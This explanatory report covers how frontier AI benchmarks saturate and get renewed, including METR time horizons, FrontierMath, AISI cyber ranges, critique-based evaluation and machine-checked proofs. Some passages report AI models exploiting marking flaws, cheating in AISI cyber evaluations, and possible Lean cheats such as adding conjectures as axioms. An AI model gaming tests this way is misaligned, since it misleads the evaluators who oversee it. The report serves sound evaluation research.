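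Much of the room left for improvement on HLE-Diamond is therefore in knowledge, which can be very specialized. One question in the original exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A benchmark with enough questions like this can stay unsaturated for a long time, but a low score on them wouldn't show that a model reasons badly. It might not even show that the model does worse than experts, since few biologists could answer the hummingbird question without looking it up.

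### What a harder question costs

Esposito and Zhang argue that renewing a benchmark has to get more expensive as models improve. A question separates the best models only if its difficulty is close to their ability. Writing one therefore takes people who can work at that level, and fewer people can as the models get better. They assume that the cost of a question rises with its difficulty, and rises faster the harder the question already is. If so, each equal gain in the models' ability raises the cost of renewal by more than the previous gain did.

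Esposito and Zhang add that private companies will spend too little on good benchmarks, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a benchmark would cost $5 million to build and be worth $10 million in total to the people who rely on it, but the builder could earn back only $2 million. Nobody would build it for profit, even though its benefits would exceed its cost. They therefore want publicly funded benchmarks whose questions stay secret and whose procedures anyone can inspect.

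Their model assumes that the cost of a useful question accelerates, but the evidence for this is thin. They use data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from micro1, a company that supplies expert labor for AI and so has an interest in that labor looking scarce. Such data can show that expert judgment is expensive today, but to show that the cost accelerates, they would need prices for comparable questions over several generations of models. The model also treats the writer's expertise as the only source of difficulty. A task can also be hard because it is long, and a competent professional could design a long task without being one of the best in the field.

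Long tasks are also expensive because people have to do them to provide a human baseline. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, with two people attempting each one. That is 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of expert work. At $300 an hour, this costs $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks, building the software they run on or marking the results.

### The race between task length and time horizon

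METR estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Suppose the best model's time horizon is 32 hours today, meaning that it completes half of all 32-hour tasks, and a team starts building a test with tasks eight times as long, at 256 hours each. At that rate, the horizon would reach 256 hours after three doublings, or 10.8 months. If the team takes six months to build the test, the best model would complete half of its tasks 4.8 months after release.

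In general, a test with tasks k times as long as today's horizon, which takes b months to build, has 3.6 × log₂(k) − b months left when it comes out. For a 32-hour horizon and a six-month build, with 50 tasks and two baselines for each, the figures are:

| Task length, relative to today's horizon | Hours per task | Months until the horizon catches up | Months left at release | Expert hours for baselines | Full-time weeks for one baseline |
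|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 64 | 3.6 | none | 6,400 | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 128 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 12,800 | 3.2 |
| 8 times | 256 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 25,600 | 6.4 |
| 16 times | 512 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 51,200 | 12.8 |
| 32 times | 1,024 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 102,400 | 25.6 |

Each row takes twice as many expert hours as the one above it but adds only 3.6 months. The last row is also optimistic, since one person would need almost the whole six-month build to finish a single baseline.

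The next renewal is worse, because once the horizon has reached 256 hours, a team that wants the same eightfold margin needs tasks of 2,048 hours. The baselines then take 204,800 expert hours, or about $61 million at $300 an hour. One person working full time would need 51 weeks to complete a single task, but the horizon would reach 2,048 hours in about 47. The team could finish sooner by splitting each task among several people, but the result would then be a baseline for a group.

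This calculation assumes that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and holds for whatever kind of work the new tasks involve, although METR measured it mostly on software. It also assumes that task length is a good proxy for difficulty, and it treats a test as finished when the best model completes half of its tasks. That threshold is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. A test is often most useful for ranking models around that point, and much less useful at release, when every model may fail nearly everything. Safety evaluators who want an upper bound on what models can do may have to give up on it earlier, as soon as models complete more than a few tasks.

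The human baselines add the most to the cost, and evaluators who only want to compare models can do without them. In FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding benchmark from the company Cognition, an agent passes if a project's maintainer would accept its change to the code, and nobody has to time a human doing the same job. The best model scored 46% when the benchmark came out in October 2026. On GDP.pdf, which tests whether models can answer questions about long documents without missing anything, the best score that month was 33%. Artificial Analysis uses both in its index of model ability and says that all nine tests in the index leave significant room for progress. So renewal can still produce tests that the best models don't master at once.

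Keeping that index up to date has meant changing it more and more often. The firm launched version 4 in January 2026, then held back updates to keep the index stable while developers released major new models. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) brought part of the next version forward because models were improving so quickly, and dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond. Version 5 followed less than eight weeks later, with two new tests and three revised ones. In version 5, the best model led the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 12 points, compared with 3 points in version 4.3. (Anyone can download an open-weight model once it is released, but Kimi's developer had not yet released this one. The lead over models already available to download was 26 points.) A reader who saw only the headline numbers could easily mistake the effect of the new tests for a change in the models.

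When the second version of CritPt came out, seven leading models already solved 30 of its 70 research-level physics questions in all five attempts. The index therefore uses only the other 40, and GPT-6 Astra has reached 72% on those. Assuming it also gets the 30 easier questions right, it scores 84% on the full set.

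## What happened when the hardest tests of 2025 and 2026 ran out?

During 2026, models used up three tests whose makers had meant them to stay hard: METR's set of tasks for measuring time horizons, the top tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and a series of simulated company networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. SWE-Bench Pro had lost its value largely because so many of its tasks were broken, but models did complete most of the tasks in these three tests. Each of the three also had flaws that affect what people can conclude from its scores.

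### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can mark the result. A typical long task is to debug a complex system in which every fix exposes another problem. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model gets six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the marking.

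As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

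METR has to estimate h and b from the same results, and this gets difficult when a model rarely fails. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks at each of one, two and four hours, ten at eight hours and six at sixteen. Two models with very different horizons would do about equally well on it:

| Task length | Success with h = 16 hours, b = 1 | Success with h = 64 hours, b = 0.5 | Expected difference, in tasks |
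|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 89% | 1.0 |
| 2 hours | 89% | 85% | 0.8 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 8 hours | 67% | 74% | 0.7 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 67% | 1.0 |

One horizon is four times the other, but the models' results differ by no more than about one task at any length, so luck could easily hide the difference. Adding 64-hour tasks would help a lot, since the first model would complete 20% of them and the second 50%. The same suite distinguishes weaker models well. If the horizons were two and eight hours, with the same values of b, the results would differ by five tasks at the four-hour length alone.

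The six attempts per task help less than expected, because a model often succeeds or fails on all six. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

METR calculates its margins of error by refitting the curve to many random suites drawn from its own tasks, each with some tasks repeated and others left out. If a model fails only a dozen or so tasks, some of these suites contain very few of the failures. The fitted curve then barely falls over the range of task lengths and reaches a 50% success rate far beyond the longest task. These suites push up the upper end of the confidence interval, while the lower end stays fairly stable.

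### How METR's suite lost its upper limit

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR enlarged it to 228 tasks, including 31 long ones. The table gives several models' time horizons, with upper 95% confidence limits, in hours. All but the last row come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Original suite: horizon | Upper limit | Ratio | Enlarged suite: horizon | Upper limit | Ratio |
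|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 21.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 12 | 60 | 5 |

The upper limit for Opus 4.5 on the original suite was already more than four times the estimate. METR didn't think the model was really that good. In a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, it said that it had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. The extra tasks brought the ratio down to 2.3, but the improvement lasted about three weeks. On February 20 METR added Opus 4.6, which succeeded on more than 80% of the suite, and the upper limit rose to five times the estimate. (Reports from before March 3 can give other figures for Opus 4.6, because METR then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.)

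The 12-hour estimate is itself uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are public cuts the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40%, to about seven hours. The difference comes from high scores on one group of machine learning tasks, and METR thinks those scores are legitimate rather than a result of contamination. The human completion times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest.

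Enlarging the suite also made progress look faster. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days on the original tasks to 131 days on the enlarged suite, partly because the horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR considers the new suite better, but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, calls even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then developed harder tasks and published results on them in November.

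The old suite could still rank models for some time after it stopped setting upper limits on their horizons. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a critique of the suite, someone replying on METR's behalf accepted that Opus 4.6's horizon was too long for the suite to measure accurately, but pointed out that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. That choice affects every model alike, so the differences between models are generally significant. Because of this advantage of paired comparisons, METR could say with some confidence that Opus 4.6 had a longer horizon than Opus 4.5, without knowing how long either was.

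### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath consists of original math problems, and Epoch AI keeps all but a dozen samples private. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem in the benchmark takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

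The marking doesn't consider how a model reaches its answer. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently with the help of a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, so the solution counted in full. A sensible mathematician would also have used the paper, though the problem may have been easier than its author intended.

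When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The record rose from 19% to 31% in January 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% in March.

Meanwhile, FrontierMath had far more errors than anyone had realized. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and the corrected version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 would have been marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was 62%.

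In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised tier and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. The revised tier has 41 private problems, so the model solved 40 of them.

Part of the jump from 38% to 97.6% comes from the corrections. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 48 private problems. If all 18 survived the revision, it would have scored 44% on the remaining 41, or 73% if it could also have solved the 12 corrected problems. Its real level on the new version was probably between the two. That still leaves a gain of at least 24 points in six months that the corrections can't explain. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

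Contamination is an obvious worry, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20 as a check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

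A similar check is possible for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI removed only seven problems in the revision, so at least 13 of the 20 it had held back remain. Astra missed one problem in the whole tier, so it solved at least 12 of those 13, or 92%. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to the held-back problems, a leak of that kind can't explain the score.

The revised answer key also looks sound. According to QbitAI, Astra solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, so for each problem, at least one model has now matched the reference answer. A model would rarely match a wrong answer by chance. Tier 4 had a serious fault for most of the time it was in use, but Epoch AI had apparently fixed it by the end.

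Epoch AI moved on to problems that no one had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model has to prove or disprove conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, writing each proof in a programming language so that a computer can check it. Five AI systems had a budget of $300 for each of 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two of them (3%).

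### The AI Security Institute's networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before and after release. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack without human help. One of the first, The Last Ones, represents the network of a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

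AISI records how many steps each attempt completes, so the range could distinguish between models long before any of them finished it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses the data and groups the steps into nine milestones. A model could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

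These networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It also predicted that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and began building harder ones.

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a way in for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

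AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, says that both models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

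The test conditions matter a good deal here. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results don't describe what members of the public could get the released models to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other limits:

- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
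- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That leaves fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting an initial foothold.

Of these, the setup error matters most for interpreting the scores, because nobody can tell from the results how often the models would have succeeded from outside the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

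GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row on Zero Energy are also weaker evidence than they look. A model with a true success rate below about 78% on this network would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of such a streak, so Astra is very reliable on it. But Zero Energy is only one network, and more runs on it can't show how the model would do on others. A July post on AISI's blog also reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations, so a success on this kind of test means little until somebody has checked how the model achieved it.

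Even the failures don't set a firm upper limit on the models' abilities. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Mythos Preview's performance on the small network in April was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token cap. A failure is therefore evidence only of what a model can't do with a given budget and setup, and someone with more money could get further.

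### What each ending supports

Two of the three tests had large faults, which had opposite effects, but faults weren't the main reason any of the three ended. The errors in FrontierMath made it too hard. If Epoch AI had left them in, the best score on Tier 4 might have stayed at around 62%, and many people would probably have concluded that models had stopped improving at research mathematics. Errors like these can't produce a high score, so 40 out of 41 is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can find the answers to problems of this type. The score doesn't measure whether the model can write a good proof or choose a question worth asking.

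The setup error in Zero Energy made that test easier, but the models still reliably compromised a hardened network that had no planted weakness. The result shouldn't be discarded, but it is evidence only about attacks that start from a foothold inside the network, not about whether the models can break in from outside.

METR's suite had no single fault of that size. The tasks mostly worked, but the models did most of them, and too few long ones were left. It is reasonable to conclude that Opus 4.6 could do most well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person a few hours, and that its horizon was longer than those of earlier models. But the suite can't be used to determine whether that horizon was 12 hours or 40, which is as serious a problem as a broken test for evaluators who need an upper limit.

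None of the three tests has the human baseline needed to conclude that the models did better than human experts. The solving times for FrontierMath and the 20 hours for AISI's small network are general estimates. METR timed people, but on few of its long tasks, and it averages only the successful attempts, so the horizon doesn't reflect how often people fail. For Zero Energy, nobody has reported how long a team of human experts would take to get through the network. Some news coverage compared the five hours of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run with the five months of human work on the range, but as Thesis9 points out, those months went into building the network.

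## Can models be tested on questions whose answers nobody knows?

For each test in the previous section, somebody knew what counted as success. Epoch AI had reference answers for FrontierMath Tier 4, and AISI knew which steps an attack on its networks had to include. If models keep improving, people may soon be unable to mark answers this way. One proposal is to have models examine each other, with people ruling only on narrow disputes. Another is to give models unsolved problems whose solutions a program could check.

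### The post-comprehension regime

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Samuele Marro and colleagues define the post-comprehension regime as the situation in which ordinary benchmarks can't measure any significant improvement in the best models. At least one of four conditions holds in it:

- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- Nobody has trustworthy reference answers. A model may propose one, but people can't practically check it.
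- People can't judge a complicated answer as a whole.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or impossible one.

Mathematicians have already had some trouble judging whole answers. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, published ten problems in February 2026 and let anyone try them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check. In mathematics, it is still easy to find questions that the best models fail, since most famous unsolved problems will do, but it is much harder to write such a question and also know the answer.

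### Models that examine each other

Marro and colleagues propose Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, which relies on the fact that people can often check a single alleged error even when they can't check the whole answer. Suppose a model's 50-page proof depends on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim is true for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few cases may believe it. A critic only has to point to n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. Anyone with a calculator can then confirm that the proof is flawed without following the rest of it.

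The method uses a pool of models. For one question, with model A as its author and model B answering, it works like this:

1. A writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model in the pool looks for faults in both. If the judges uphold a single objection, the question is dropped, so A can't win by asking nonsense.
3. B answers the question. If B gives up, A wins.
4. A either accepts B's answer, and B wins, or objects to something specific. The objection can be an error, or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check in a reasonable time.
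5. A and B can argue about the objection for up to five turns each. The models that aren't involved then vote on that objection alone. A unanimous vote stands, and otherwise people decide. If they can't, the result doesn't count.

An answer is critique-resilient if a given set of critics, with a given budget, produces no objection of this kind that the judges uphold. The method uses critique resilience in place of correctness. Critics can object to gaps because B could otherwise hide a mistake in an unreadable answer. But the judges rule only on what A alleges, so if B's answer is wrong and A misidentifies the mistake, they reject the objection and B wins.

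### From wins and losses to a ranking

Marro and colleagues turn the results into scores with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

Here p is the chance that the answering model wins, β is its strength as an answerer, and θ is the difficulty of the question. If strength and difficulty are equal, p is 50%. If β is 1.5 and θ is 0.5, the difference is 1, so p is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of −1 gives 27%.

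A program finds the model strengths and question difficulties that together best fit all the wins and losses, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard. It treats each question's difficulty as the usual difficulty of questions by the model that wrote it, plus an adjustment for that question. Every model therefore also gets a score for how well it writes questions and spots errors.

METR's time-horizon curve has the same mathematical form, but METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has no human working times, so its scores have no external scale. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every strength and every difficulty would not change the results. The method can therefore rank models against each other, but it can't show whether any of them is better than a human expert unless experts answer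 the questions too.

### A trial with eight models

The trial covered mathematics and used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas, for a total of 352, and the other seven models tried to answer each one. Removing the faulty questions left 1,897 pairs of a question and an answering model. The models that wrote the questions disputed 618 answers. The model judges settled nearly all of these disputes unanimously, and 44 went to people with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. The human judging took about 90 hours.

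Marro and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with scores on three existing math competitions. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models differed widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They fell into three groups: four leading models close together, then three older or smaller ones, then GPT-3.5. If the competitions sort the models into the same groups, a method that found the groups but ordered the models within them at random would get a correlation of 0.83 on average. The trial is therefore good evidence that the method can tell GPT-5.2 from GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence that it can separate the leading models, which saturated benchmarks can no longer do.

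The team also tried replacing the human judges with each of the models, and the ranking hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This is encouraging because a weak model judging stronger ones is in roughly the position people would be in if models overtook them. But people had decided so few disputes that replacing them could only have had a small effect. Most objections were also sound. The model judges upheld 566 objections to answers and rejected only ten, so a judge who upheld every objection would nearly always have been right. A harder test would include models trained to win arguments with false objections, or to make errors that a limited judge can't recognize. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could make the method falsely reassuring.

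The questions were within human reach. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrote a problem about finding the singular points and genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴, which could be an exercise in a graduate course. The team needed questions like this to compare the results with human judgment, but as a result nobody has yet tried the method under the conditions it was designed for.

Surviving criticism also doesn't prove that an answer is right. As a partial check, the team had GPT-5.4 look for contradictions between unrefuted answers to the same question. It found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%, so critics had missed at least one wrong answer in each of those pairs. For pairs of leading models the rate was at most 0.4%, which the team takes as a sign that the method will miss fewer errors as models improve. That may be too optimistic, because if the leading models all make the same mistake,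 their answers will agree and a search for contradictions won't find it.

Another limit would appear if one model pulled far ahead of the rest. Because authors have to answer their own questions correctly, the strongest model would face only questions that weaker models could answer. It might get nearly all of them right, and the results would then set no clear upper limit on its strength. Authors can partly avoid this by asking questions that are easier to write than to answer. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors.

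### Unsolved problems that a program can mark

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Until 2026 nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill in a grid of that size, too many to try, but a laptop can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

This is one of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI built on the idea that a test can go beyond human ability and still be easy to mark. Mathematicians propose problems that people have seriously tried and failed to solve, and a three-person editorial board decides which are interesting enough to include. The board sorts them into four categories, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough", which is for problems whose solution would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all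 of mathematics. Each problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that checks proposed solutions, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Models get four attempts at each problem and can search the web and run code.

The benchmark had 50 problems by the end of July 2026, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. On August 11 Epoch AI credited humans with solving an algebra problem about a structure called M23, although AI had contributed. One of the solution's authors thought it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The next day Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and applied it to several.

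Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark because it retires each problem once somebody solves it. Otherwise, a later model could look up the solution. The benchmark can show when AI first solved a problem, but it is poorly suited to comparing this year's models with next year's.

A percentage score would also be hard to interpret. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. The highest possible score would therefore be between 60% and 90%, and nobody can find the exact figure without settling the problems.

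It is just as hard to know in advance how difficult an open problem is. Many good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve some of them, while others have had little attention. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first success, in March 2026. The problem was a conjecture that two mathematicians had published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts. In July Epoch AI removed it because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. By September Epoch AI had dropped four others. In two cases the verifiers might have failed to recognize a correct solution, and in another the solution might have been too large to check.

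Solving one of these problems is still strong evidence of ability, since people have tried and failed to solve it. The evidence is stronger if they tried harder. Failing to solve one is much weaker evidence of inability, because the problem may have no solution.

Optimization tasks avoid some of these difficulties. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. A program can time the result, nobody has to know the best possible speed, and a later model can beat an earlier one on the same task. The human record is just one point on the scale, although improvements will presumably get smaller as models approach that limit.

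### Problems that only a few people have solved

First Proof avoids the risk that a problem has no solution by using problems that mathematicians have already solved in their own research but haven't published. A few people know each answer, but no model can have been trained on it.

After the informal first round, the organizers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round. The organizers first gave the candidate problems to several models for 30 minutes each, to remove any that followed quickly from known results. They then gave four AI systems 24 hours to solve the ten chosen problems without human help. At least two expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only repairs so routine that nobody would have to check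 them again.

At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The referees often found that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A program that compared only final answers would have missed these gaps.

The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work. One system solved a problem about random processes that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and it used an approach they hadn't thought of. The time a person needs also depends heavily on prior knowledge. Richard Schwartz, who contributed a problem about Möbius bands, expected a good graduate student to solve it fairly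 quickly using a proof he had published, but thought it might take years without that proof. Three systems adapted the published proof.

The results of the third round came out on October 14, 2026. This time referees scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The negative scores gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they were unsure. Four of the five entrants were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check their work. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind them:

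| System | Underlying models | Correct solutions, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the problems and got three of the other five right. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems than in June. That month, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system had got six or seven basically right. The problems were different, so an easier set could explain part of the improvement. But the organizers had raised the maximum length of the human proofs from eight pages to twelve, which doesn't suggest they were trying to make the test easier.

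Ten problems are enough to distinguish a system that solves nine from one that solves none, but not from one that solves seven. If two equally good systems got different results on only two problems, one or the other would win both half the time. The ranking also depends heavily on the harness. MerLean solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, though it was built partly on the same model. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, which works out to about $210 and about $5 per correct solution.

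At least one system solved every problem in the third round, so this test may not stay hard for long either. Contributors could submit problems with longer proofs, but people still have to solve each problem first, and referees have to be able to read the results. The third round needed thirty experts for two days of refereeing, and every new system adds to that work. The problems also lose much of their value once the solutions are public. *Continual Graph Memory* reports a run of its own harness on the third round's problems, with the published answers withheld from the harness. A language model marked the results against those answers but didn't review the proofs. The next official round, with new problems, is due in January 2027.

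### Machine-checked proof

Computers can check a proof if it is written in a suitable language. The best known is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The writer spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. If a step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof.

FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 conjectures on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, uses this way of marking. Adamczewski and Bloom wrote or selected a Lean statement of each conjecture. A model could cheat by, for example, adding the conjecture as an axiom, or redefining "prime number" so that a hard statement about primes became trivial. A separate checker therefore accepts a proof only if its statement and definitions are identical to the originals and it uses no extra axioms.

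Using Lean to check proofs of open conjectures has several advantages over the verifiers in Open Problems. Most open questions in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object such as a grid, and Lean can check proofs for many of them. Models can also succeed on a false conjecture by disproving it. A proof that Lean accepts settles the question, whereas some of the Open Problems verifiers accept strong numerical evidence. Unlike First Proof, the benchmark needs no referees, so anyone can run a new model on all the problems at any time. Comparing models gets harder as proofs are published, but evaluators can leave out conjectures resolved before a model's training data ends.

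Marro and colleagues are skeptical that formal proof can solve the wider problem. They argue that if an AI-written formal proof is too long for people to read, people have to trust the AI system they were trying to evaluate. This seems wrong for a setup like Adamczewski and Bloom's, where people have to trust the kernel and the checking software, neither of which depends on the model that wrote the proof. People also have to read the statement, but it is usually short. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a major intermediate result on the way to the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

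Marro and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that a formal statement can be wrong. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, a model may prove something much easier than the original, and the kernel will still accept the proof. An expert can check one translation with little work, but the work adds up when there are hundreds. When OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems that month, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

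Formal marking can also underestimate a model. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on published results that nobody has added to Lean's library. The model would then have to prove those results from scratch within its budget. This is one reason Epoch AI didn't use Lean for Open Problems, where it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalization.

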